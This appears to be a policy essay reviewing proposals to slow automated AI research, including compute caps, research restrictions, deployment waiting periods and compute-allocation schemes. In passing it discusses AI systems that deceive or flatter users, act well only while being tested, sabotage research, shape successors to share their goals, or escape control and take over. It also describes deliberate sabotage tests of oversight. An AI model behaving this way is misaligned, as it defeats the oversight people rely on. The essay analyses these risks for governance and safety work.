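The reports would have to be frequent. Chan and colleagues note that AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work without close supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. An annual report could miss such a change, and a quarterly one would show it at only one or two points. Chan and colleagues also suggest that outside evaluators could test models before a company uses them internally, or work inside AI companies as bank supervisors do in banks.

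In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose more detailed measures, such as how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to equipment and computing instead of staff. They also recommend telling an AI system to sabotage research to see whether the company's normal oversight catches it. This would test directly whether oversight works, whereas counting hours of human review only measures effort.

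Governments cannot tell from these figures when to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed values at which its published automation measures would trigger limits. Setting such values is hard partly because nobody knows what level of automation is too dangerous. But if officials wait until the numbers rise to debate a threshold, the debate will add to the delay. Officials could set a provisional threshold for closer inspection now, which would be easier to justify than a threshold for a shutdown.

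Chan and colleagues describe several responses that governments could prepare in advance:

- Conditions for continued development, such as better monitoring or a limit on how much capabilities may increase in a given period.
- Tools for checking whether companies and countries keep agreements to slow down.
- Procedures with data centre operators for pausing particular research workloads.
- Isolated computing environments for risky tests and some uses of AI researchers.
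- Emergency plans and war games for rapid AI progress, loss of control and international conflict.

They also warn that a badly designed power to pause research could let a government slow every company except its favourite. The Commerce Department's sudden order in June shows why companies might worry about this, whether or not the order was justified. Agreeing on clear criteria and a right of appeal before an emergency could make the response both fairer and faster, since these safeguards would then add little delay.

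### Whether the brakes speed up too

AI could also help people react faster, by finding flaws in models, monitoring other AI systems or drafting rules. But this work could still fall behind if AI speeds it up less than the work it is meant to control. Suppose a dangerous capability and the protection against it would each take 12 months to develop without AI. If AI triples the speed of capabilities research and doubles the speed of safety research, the capability arrives after four months and the protection after six, leaving two months without protection.

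The balance is likely to differ between fields. Chan and colleagues expect that defences against cyberattacks could keep pace with the attacks, since both are largely digital. Protection against biological threats depends more on physical work. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer the vaccine. Government decisions are also hard to accelerate, because legislators still have to agree on a bill even if an AI system drafts it in minutes.

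The strongest evidence that AI can speed up safety research is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study at Anthropic by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues. AI agents worked as researchers on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

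This result is important because it covers several kinds of failure and compares the agents with skilled people. But the researchers had already described each failure and found a way to measure it, so the agents could try many methods and keep the ones that scored best. AI already does this kind of work well. The Hugging Face breach, by contrast, involved behaviour that the tests were not designed to detect. The study also does not show whether the methods would work on frontier models, which may be better at recognising a test and behaving well only while it lasts.

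Choosing which safety ideas to pursue seems harder for AI. In *TASTE*, also from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, versus 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

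The test has its own limits, because experts often disagree about research proposals, as the 77% figure shows, and some of the ideas they reject may turn out to be good. But the newer models did no better on the test than their predecessors, despite being much better at mathematics and programming. If that pattern holds, AI will speed up safety research mostly where people have already identified the problem and built a way to measure success. People would still have to find the problems that nobody has measured yet, and would have less time to do so as capabilities research accelerates.

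## Whether acting at one point can stop a loop

Governments tend to respond late to AI progress, so it matters how much a single measure can achieve once it takes effect. Compute may be the easiest thing to limit, because officials can count chips. The objection to a single measure is that AI progress has several sources, and the others will make up for whichever one is restricted.

### The argument for ineffectiveness

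Some supporters of strict controls accept that a government cap on the compute anyone may use to train a model would fail on its own. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they point out that AI improves through both computing power and better algorithms, so limiting only one "would allow AI capabilities to improve through the other".

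The faster algorithms improve, the sooner they would undo a compute cap. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how long it would be before developers could train a dangerous model within the cap, if doing so initially takes 100 times the compute allowed.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until the model fits under the cap |
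|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a single chip could do the work of those 16 after about two and a half years. Barnett thinks controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

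AI could speed up this erosion. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that some algorithmic improvements work even with little compute. It concludes that the strictest hardware controls "would not suffice to stifle language modeling progress". Because experiments on such improvements take little compute, the paper predicts that automated search will be especially good at finding them. The research loop would then produce progress that a compute cap does not prevent.

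A company barred from training a larger model still has money from its revenue and investors. It can use that money to hire more researchers, buy better data, or let existing models work longer on each problem. It could also try to spread one training run over many small clusters that nobody monitors, or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A cap makes all these methods more valuable, so companies will put more effort into them.

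### Restricting research as well as compute

MIRI's draft agreement responds to this argument by restricting algorithms too. The United States and China would lead a coalition that controls three things:

- **Training:** The agreement bans training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
- **Chips:** Governments locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s to keep them in monitored facilities.
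- **Research:** Governments ban research that advances general AI capabilities towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

The training ban sets a strict limit, about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research. First, ordinary algorithmic progress would gradually undermine the training limit. Second, progress can come in sudden advances. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed for language models about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress at the usual pace. Third, somebody might develop a different approach to AI that needs far less compute. A sudden advance or a new approach would be particularly dangerous because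 governments might have little warning.

Research is harder to monitor than chips because ideas can't be detected through electricity use. The draft relies on interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and intelligence services. This could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs use only known methods. An unfamiliar algorithm in one of these runs would suggest that someone had done banned research.

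Barnett expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. But rules aimed at human researchers become much less effective once AI systems can do the research. Governments would then have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. Monitoring use is much harder because running a frontier model takes only a few chips, whereas training one may take 10,000 to 100,000.

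Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate AI research. OpenAI's agents now complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff give them, so the limits in the 2025 draft may already be too late to avoid the need to monitor how people use models.

The draft also has serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Their proposal supports the claim that a cap on training compute would fail by itself, and they conclude that governments should control compute and algorithms together.

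### Links within a loop and loops side by side

The three-channel condition from Cunningham and colleagues can test the argument more precisely. Acceleration sustains itself if the three channels (research, money for training compute and data, and money for research compute) add up to more than 1.

Elasticities multiply within a channel, so reducing any one of them to zero breaks the whole channel. This leaves the other channels in place because the channels are added together.

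The table shows which links each channel uses.

| Link | Research | Money for training compute and data | Money for research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency → capabilities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capabilities → output or revenue | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capabilities → research | Yes | No | No |
| Training compute and data → capabilities | No | Yes | No |
| Experimental and inference compute → research | No | No | Yes |

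No link appears in all three channels, so no measure that acts on just one elasticity can break them all. Two links each appear in two channels. Breaking the link from better algorithms to better AI systems would leave only the channel in which money pays for training compute and data, while breaking the link from better AI systems to money would leave only the research channel. The direct effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries also affects two channels, because it is part of the number the formula divides them by, but no obvious policy would change it.

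But all three channels pass through AI capabilities, so a rule that directly limited how capable new models could be, including those used only inside a company, would act on every channel. The caps on monthly capability growth that Ord lists are an example. Such a rule needs a reliable measure of capability, and Barnett warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities. Compute is easier to measure but is a weaker guide to what a model can do.

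A made-up example shows when one measure is enough. In both cases below, the research channel starts at 0.6, close to what the 9% estimate for Anthropic implies. The strengths of the money channels are illustrative.

| | Money channels of 0.3 each | Money channels of 0.4 each |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| Halve the research channel | 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9 | 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.1 |
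| Halve the effect of algorithms on capabilities | 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.75 | 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.9 |
| Halve the effect of capabilities on revenue | 0.6 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0 |

Halving the research channel ends self-sustaining acceleration in the first case but not in the second, so whether a measure works can depend on channels it doesn't touch. In the second case, halving the effect of algorithms on capabilities would be enough, because it weakens two channels at once.

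A deeper cut to the research channel could also work. With money channels of 0.4 each, the research channel would have to fall below 0.2, a cut of two thirds. If the money channels alone added up to more than 1, no restriction on research could end the acceleration. Proving that acting on research is futile would require showing that they do, and nobody has estimated these channels well enough to show this or rule it out.

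The example also assumes that the remaining channels stay the same, but a restricted company would move its money elsewhere. With two money channels of 0.3 each, the measure on research would fail if both grew by more than a sixth in response.

Moving money from researchers to chips does not necessarily strengthen the channel. The company gets a one-time increase in chips, but the channel becomes stronger only if each further 1% of chips then brings a larger gain than before. This happens if chips are good substitutes for researchers, because the company can then rely on chips for a larger share of its research. If chips and researchers are complements, each further 1% brings a smaller gain and the channel weakens.

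### Whether better algorithms need more compute

The most important case of substitution is between compute and algorithms. If researchers can keep improving algorithms without more compute, a limit on compute will become less effective over time. If they can't, the limit will slow algorithmic progress as well as compute growth.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this with 36 innovations used in training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett used the original publication to add up the compute used in its experiments and estimate the capacity of the hardware. Barnett then counted how many innovations would have fit under various caps.

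Even severe caps, one equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 and another of eight H100 chips, would each have allowed about half of the innovations. A quarter needed almost no computation, mostly because they performed the same mathematical operations more efficiently. Researchers could test these without training whole models, although the tests often needed many chips.

Other features of the study suggest that a cap would have a larger effect than these numbers indicate. The publications leave out many failed experiments and some of the later work showing that an idea still held for larger models. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, the compute used per innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. However, researchers under a cap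 would probably waste less compute and look for ideas that take less of it to test.

Counting innovations also gives each one equal weight, but Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the progress they could explain to just two, and both help more as models get larger.

Both findings can be true because a compute limit can fail to prevent an invention but still block much of its benefit. The transformer is an example. Barnett estimates that its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 operations on a machine with eight chips. That is 1/250 of the level at which MIRI's agreement would require approval, so a compute cap would not have stopped them. But much of the transformer's advantage appeared only later, in far larger training runs that a cap would have prevented.

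According to Gundlach's group, as reported by Cunningham and colleagues, algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. At 1.5-fold a year, closing a hundredfold gap would take more than 11 years, compared with about four years if efficiency triples every year. The slower rate may not last, because researchers would have a stronger reason to improve small training runs if large ones were illegal.

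Much of the evidence against an intelligence explosion is also evidence that compute limits would be effective. If algorithms improve only when compute grows, AI researchers cannot achieve an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, and limiting chips slows software as well as hardware. An explosion is more plausible, and a compute limit less useful, if algorithms can improve without more compute.

A sceptic who expects compute shortages to prevent an explosion therefore needs a separate reason, such as smuggling, to call compute limits useless. The limits work worst in the scenario that most worries their supporters, where software alone can drive an explosion. In that case, governments would have to control research or the use of AI in research. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates conflict, leaving open whether compute shortages would prevent an explosion or software alone could drive one.

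### Compute as a control point

The case for controlling compute predates today's research agents. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that compute has four properties that make it easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models:

- **Detectable:** Large-scale AI needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.
- **Excludable:** A government can keep someone from getting a chip, whereas files are easy to copy.
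- **Quantifiable:** Regulators can measure and verify computing power.
- **Concentrated:** A few companies control key stages of chip production, such as design and fabrication.

The group included researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, who disagreed about which controls would be desirable. They described ways to use compute to monitor AI development, direct resources towards beneficial projects, and enforce rules. One option was to change the overall pace of AI progress. They listed limits of the approach, including algorithmic and hardware progress, evasion, and specialised models that are dangerous but need little compute.

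The three-channel condition shows another advantage of chips as a control point. A company uses chips to train models, test ideas and run AI researchers, so a limit on its total chips acts on several links at once. The limit also breaks the link between revenue and compute that both money channels rely on, because the company can no longer spend extra revenue on more chips.

In the second case of the example, the channels are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. Suppose that data accounts for a quarter of the channel that pays for training compute and data. A fixed stock of chips would reduce that channel to 0.1 and the channel that pays for research compute to zero. The research channel would stay at 0.6, so the total would fall from 1.4 to 0.7. But if better AI raised the research channel above 0.9, the total would exceed 1 and acceleration could sustain itself without new chips.

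A cap on the size of each training run alone would still let a company buy more chips and use them for small experiments or to run AI researchers. A cap on total chips restricts all three uses, but it also limits the chips the company has for serving customers. Barnett describes an intermediate option, a budget of computing operations for a fixed period such as a month.

Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing to protect privacy and avoid unnecessary burdens. If algorithmic progress made it possible to train or run dangerous models on small machines, governments would have to give up either this exemption or effective control. Restricting some research may allow governments to leave ordinary computers alone.

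### Meadows on where to intervene

The systems analyst Donella Meadows ranked twelve kinds of places to intervene in a complex system, from least to most effective. Her examples include household electricity, fishing and national economies. She put changes to numbers, such as taxes and standards, at the bottom of the list. Four entries from the middle bear most directly on feedback loops:

| Rank (1 is most effective) | Place to intervene | Example in AI development |
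|---|---|---|
| 9 | Length of delays | Agree on emergency procedures in advance |
| 8 | Strength of balancing loops | Give regulators more power to respond to dangerous models |
| 7 | Strength of reinforcing loops | Make AI contribute less to building its successors |
| 6 | Access to information | Require companies to report how much research AI does |

The examples in the last column apply her categories to AI; they are not hers.

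Meadows thought that weakening a reinforcing loop is usually more powerful than strengthening the balancing loops that oppose it. Balancing loops have limits and take time to work, and slower growth gives them that time. She compared this to slowing down a car that is going too fast rather than calling for more responsive brakes. For AI, this favours slowing the research loop over relying on regulators to react faster.

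Meadows thought changing a number was the least effective kind of intervention, except when the number controls the strength of a reinforcing loop, as an interest rate does. A compute cap that only makes each training run a little smaller would therefore belong at the bottom of her ranking, but a cap would rank much higher if it prevented revenue from buying more compute or better algorithms from delivering their full benefit.

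Her ranking of information is also relevant. From 1986, the US government required factories to publish their emissions of hazardous air pollutants. Emissions fell 40% by 1990, although the programme did not limit them or fine factories for them. Requiring AI companies to report research automation might have a weaker effect, since rapid progress attracts investors while pollution embarrasses a company. The reports would still give governments information they need to act.

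Systems theorists call it "policy resistance" when people respond to a measure in ways that cancel its effect. Those who argue that acting at one point is ineffective expect this to happen in AI. A compute cap does not change a company's desire to build the best model, so the company looks for another way to build it.

Meadows describes how traditional controls on fishing worked until radar and drift nets let a few people wipe out the fish. The controls had stayed the same while fishing became more powerful. As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold could fail in the same way. The example also suggests that governments could, for example, review the threshold regularly or restrict the methods that get around it.

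However, companies that adapt to a cap may offset only part of its effect. If the cap would have delayed a capability by two years and their workarounds recover 18 months, six months of delay remain.

The ranking is weak evidence about AI. Meadows first wrote it down during a meeting and later revised it. She called it a work in progress and warned against using it as a recipe. The ranking is a reason to consider the strength of the research loop before the speed of the response, but it cannot show how strong that loop is or whether a particular cap would weaken it.

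### What happens below the threshold

Progress can continue even after a measure ends self-sustaining acceleration. If the return to research is about 1, as in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency can keep tripling every year as long as companies keep tripling their staff and research compute, even if AI's contribution to research does not increase.

Larger training runs add to this. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency triples, the combined increase is 12-fold. If every tenfold increase adds 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, models would gain about 16 points a year, which is the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

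Progress would continue for a while even if staff and compute stopped growing. Suppose efficiency takes a year to double at first, and the total that must exceed 1 is 0.9. Each doubling would then take about 7% longer than the last, but efficiency would still improve about a thousandfold in 14 years. The same improvement would take 10 years if the growth rate stayed constant, and 7.5 years if the total were 1.1.

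## How much delay each kind of slowdown buys

A company or government can slow the research loop by postponing a training run, temporarily keeping new models out of research, or limiting research compute. Estimates of the resulting delay range from a few days to about a year. Much of the difference depends on how strict the measure is and whether it affects the loop once or in every cycle.

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

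In his 30 November essay, Amodei announced two voluntary steps and proposed a law. Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. The law would require every frontier company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen the period substantially.

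A day later, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The waiting periods do more:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
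|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's latest model to estimate delays to a later milestone, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

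These results are consistent with each other because they measure the delay at different points. A waiting period delays the point when AI can do all AI research by roughly the length of the wait. It delays the point when AI can do nearly all white-collar work by about twice as long, and superintelligence by slightly more than that. One person may therefore quote "two months" for a 60-day wait and another "four months" even though they agree completely about how AI will develop.

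None of these delays comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

### Why a six-week pause buys only days

Anthropic postponed one training run from November to January, but the rest of its research continued. Its staff and agents can still run experiments with existing models, and the chips meant for the training run can do other work. Pretraining can use any better methods the staff and agents have found by January, so the resulting model should be more capable than one started in November.

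A rough calculation shows why the loss is small. If final training runs take about 10% of Anthropic's research compute, as was estimated for OpenAI in 2024, six weeks of pretraining use about as much compute as four days of all its research. The company doesn't lose even that compute if it spends it on experiments instead. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, but the loss would still be small unless the estimate were far too low.

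*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is judging the delay by its effect on competition. If Anthropic's next model reaches customers six weeks late, the company could lose much of its lead over rivals, even though the pause delays dangerous AI in general by only a few days.

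The pause may also be worth more than its effect on capabilities suggests. Amodei says its main purpose is to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights can't be stolen before they exist, so the security team gets the full six weeks. Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted the decision.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case the pause would delay nothing. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false claim of this kind. Outsiders cannot tell whether the pause causes any delay without knowing what the company had planned.

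### Why a waiting period adds up

A waiting period affects every new model, so its effects accumulate. A toy model illustrates this. Suppose that progress is proportional to the capability of the AI that researchers are using, and that a rule keeps each improvement out of research for a fixed time. If C is capability, g is the yearly growth rate without the rule, and τ (tau) is the waiting period in years, then:

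dC/dt = g × C(t − τ)

Researchers always work with the capability level of one waiting period ago. After an initial adjustment, capability grows exponentially at a lower rate, k, which satisfies:

k = g × e^(−kτ)

With a 60-day wait (τ = 0.164), a growth rate of 1 a year, at which capability multiplies by about 2.7 every year, falls to about 0.87, and a growth rate of 5 a year falls to about 3.0. The table shows the steady growth rates and how much longer a tenfold gain in capability takes at those rates.

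| Waiting period | Growth rate of 1 falls to | Delay to a tenfold gain | Growth rate of 5 falls to | Delay to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.96 | 32 days | 4.2 | 30 days |
| 60 days | 0.87 | 129 days | 3.0 | 109 days |
| 90 days | 0.82 | 188 days | 2.6 | 153 days |
| 9 months | 0.63 | 503 days | 1.6 | 372 days |

A waiting period delays each 2.7-fold gain in capability by at most the length of the wait, however fast AI is improving. A tenfold gain consists of 2.3 such steps, so a 60-day wait can delay it by at most 138 days.

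A waiting period slows progress by a much larger percentage when progress is fast. At a growth rate of 1, a tenfold gain takes 840 days without a waiting period and 15% longer with a 60-day wait. At a growth rate of 5, it takes 168 days without a waiting period and 65% longer with the same wait. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) uses this pattern to argue that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose a waiting period, because they should expect it to change little.

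Longer waits produce less delay per day of waiting. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days, compared with 2.1 days for a 60-day wait. The toy model shows the same pattern, because slower growth leaves a smaller gap between the newest model and the one researchers are using. Gould and Bostock similarly attribute the modest total delay to research continuing with a model that is only slightly behind.

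The toy model cannot confirm their estimates, because it leaves out people and compute and assumes that companies would otherwise use every improvement immediately. It gives a delay of 129 days for a 60-day wait, which is close to their 126 only by coincidence, since a target other than a tenfold gain would have given a different number.

### What a waiting period would cover

The delay an actual rule would cause depends on which models must wait. Lifland's estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models. If a company improved its models in many small steps, none of which counted as significant on its own, the rule might rarely apply.

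annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, addresses this by comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait. Small improvements then add up until they trigger the rule. Before testing a version, the developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of its exact weights. For a set number of days, the company could use that version only for safety testing.

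The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90 because some problems in more capable models take longer to find, such as failures that appear only when many agents work together or when a task runs for a long time. An auditor could release one version early in an emergency, such as to replace a model that is already causing harm.

Under this proposal, developers could keep training a model while its earlier versions wait. annawang also considered blocking further training, but expected that developers would then submit fewer versions for testing, and that algorithms would keep improving during the pause, which could make progress jump once training resumed.

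A waiting period gives testers time with each model before it can influence its successor. The AI Futures Project adds that the public might get a model before the company's researchers can use it, which would help society respond. A wait also delays the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or shape the next model to share its goals. The number of days by which the wait delays superintelligence does not measure these benefits.

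### Capping research compute

A research compute cap limits how much research companies can do but still lets them use their newest models for it. The cap covers experiments, training, producing training data, and the AI agents that help with this work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

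In their example, a company initially spends 64% of its compute on such research. Capping that share at 15% would cut its research compute by a factor of about 4.3. But the company's total compute keeps growing, and its research compute grows with it. If the total doubles every seven months, the cap delays the growth of research compute by about 15 months.

Limiting research to a fixed percentage of a company's compute therefore keeps its research compute a constant 15 months behind where it would otherwise be. If compute is the main limit on progress, the delay in capabilities starts near zero and grows towards 15 months, which makes the estimate of a year plausible. To delay capabilities further, the government would have to lower the percentage or limit the growth of total compute.

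The cap would also change where the company's money comes from. Larsen and Dean show an allocation in which capabilities research gets about 20% of compute and the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. If customers want that much more AI, the company earns more and can buy more chips. But only a small part of those chips could go to research under the cap, so the company's total compute would have to grow by an extra factor of 4.3 to cancel the effect of a 15% limit.

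The case for a cap is stronger if experimental compute is scarce. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, cutting research compute from 64% to 15% of the total would slow software progress to about 52% of its previous pace if labour stayed the same. The slowdown would be larger in practice, because the cap would also limit the AI agents that supply much of the labour.

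Tadepalli also argues that METR credited too much of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. After accounting for this extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's 80%. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, removing AI but keeping the extra compute would slow it by less than 25%, rather than 40%. Restricting which models researchers may use would therefore slow development less than METR's figure implies, and limiting research compute would slow it more.

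### Caps and waiting periods compared

The estimated delays of a year for caps and about four months for waiting periods come from a strict cap and a short wait, so they don't show that caps work three times as well. The estimate for caps assumes that companies cut research compute by more than three quarters, while a 60-day wait leaves researchers with models only two months old. The AI Futures Project's August proposal included a nine-month wait, which delays a tenfold gain by a year or more in the toy model.

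The August proposal would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. The project found that these limits slow progress more at lower capability levels, while a nine-month wait slows it more at higher ones. It considers time at high capability levels more valuable, because the risks are greater then and more capable AI can contribute more to safety research.

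This favours waiting periods, but they take longer to have much effect. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, so that the cap slows progress immediately and the wait restrains it later, but if one were much easier to introduce, they would support that one. They call the post rough and say they may well change their minds.

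In the toy model, combining a cap with a wait delays progress more than either does alone. Suppose capability grows at a rate of 5 a year and the cap halves the speed of research. The cap alone then delays a tenfold gain by 168 days, and a 60-day wait alone delays it by 109 days. Together they delay it by 287 days, slightly more than the sum of the two.

The same post describes a "freeze", which bars any model above a fixed capability level from AI research. Unlike a waiting period, a freeze doesn't let researchers move to better models over time. Once they are using models at the limit, AI's contribution to research stops growing unless companies run more copies or learn to use existing models better. A freeze could therefore cause much more delay than a waiting period, but only if officials can measure capability well enough to enforce it.

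Caps also require audited disclosure. Larsen and Dean want companies to log all their computing work, classify it by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that waiting periods need the same system. An auditor cannot confirm that a new model is not being used for research without knowing how the company uses its compute.

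Classifying research is the hardest part. An experiment that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful, and the same data can serve both safety and capabilities research. Larsen and Dean would count towards the cap any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This makes the cap stricter but could discourage useful safety work. The starting date is also optimistic, since they published the proposal on 18 November and companies would have had about six weeks to build the system.

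IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* suggests moving resources only if automated research passes a threshold for severe risk. Companies could then, for example, shift compute and staff to serving customers and developing new applications. This avoids slowing research unnecessarily if the danger never appears, but it causes no delay until someone detects that research has passed the threshold.

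### Slowing down at the right time

A delay is most useful in the period when people can do the most with it. Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, calls this period a "critical window". For alignment research, it may come when models are close enough to dangerous ones for researchers to study the relevant problems, but cannot yet cause a catastrophe.

Suppose AI would normally pass through this window in 12 months. A six-month pause before the window makes it start later, but it still lasts 12 months. Halving the pace of progress during the window makes it last 24 months. The early pause could shorten the window if better chips and algorithms accumulate in the meantime. If progress is 20% faster after the pause, the window lasts ten months.

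Such a build-up of unused potential is called an "overhang", and it does not always cause a jump. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, rapid catch-up after a limit on training compute requires both that the limit ends suddenly or people evade it, and that progress can largely return to its earlier path. A limit that rises gradually avoids a sudden end. Calero adds that several years of weaker demand for chips might slow the chip industry, which would make the overhang grow more slowly.

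Calero recommends several limits at once:

- A yearly cap on the total compute each company may use for research and development.
- A tax on research compute below that cap, with higher rates for companies that use more.
- A cap on the compute for any single training run, so that a company cannot put its whole allowance into one huge model.

Companies could earn a higher research cap by showing that they can manage faster progress safely. This would give them a commercial reason to invest in safety research.

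The cap is meant for dangers that might appear suddenly, such as AI that escapes human control. The tax suits harms that increase gradually and is more flexible, because companies can still pay for their most valuable research. But as AI becomes more profitable, companies will be willing to pay more, so a fixed tax rate slows them less each year. To slow job losses, Calero proposes a separate tax on the use of highly capable AI, because limiting research does not control how quickly employers adopt existing models.

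Unlike the AI Futures Project, Calero does not estimate how many months the package would delay development, and the curves in the essay only illustrate the argument. They give good reason to think that a short pause long before the critical window wastes most of its potential. They are less useful for deciding when to act, since people may not recognise the window even while they are in it. Calero therefore favours limits that governments can tighten or relax as evidence comes in.

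Governments could also limit risk directly and let that limit determine the pace of development. In the AI Futures Project's August example, going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything takes a year and a half at full speed, with a 75% chance of an AI takeover. Having outside assessors keep each company's risk below a limit averaging about 1% a month might reduce the total risk to around 40%.

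The project said this kind of scheme would be ideal if it were run well, because it rewards safer methods as well as slower progress. But the scheme relies on risk estimates that companies will dispute and that nobody yet knows how to make reliably. In December, Lifland preferred capping research compute to blocking models whose safety measures had not kept up.

### More safety research without more delay

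A company can also increase safety research without slowing its progress by taking the compute from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares this with taking the compute from capabilities research. In the baseline, the company uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. The company then takes 18 months to get from fully automated coding to AI that beats top experts.

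Both sources provide the same additional safety compute, but they have different side effects:

- **Taking it from customers** leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Customers get less service in the meantime.
- **Taking it from capabilities research** gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. But people also use dangerous models for longer before better ones replace them, and customers wait longer for the finished system.

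In one test, customers give up about two months' worth of services during the 18 months. If the company spends most of the additional safety compute early, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial chance is lower. Early work is more valuable because its findings reduce the danger for the rest of the period. The best rule Gan tested that also slows capabilities research lowers the chance of a catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

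Measuring a policy only by the delay it causes would miss most of the benefit here, which comes with no delay. But this holds only while customers give up a modest amount of compute. The less compute they have left, the more they lose from each further cut, so a larger safety programme would have to take more compute from capabilities research.

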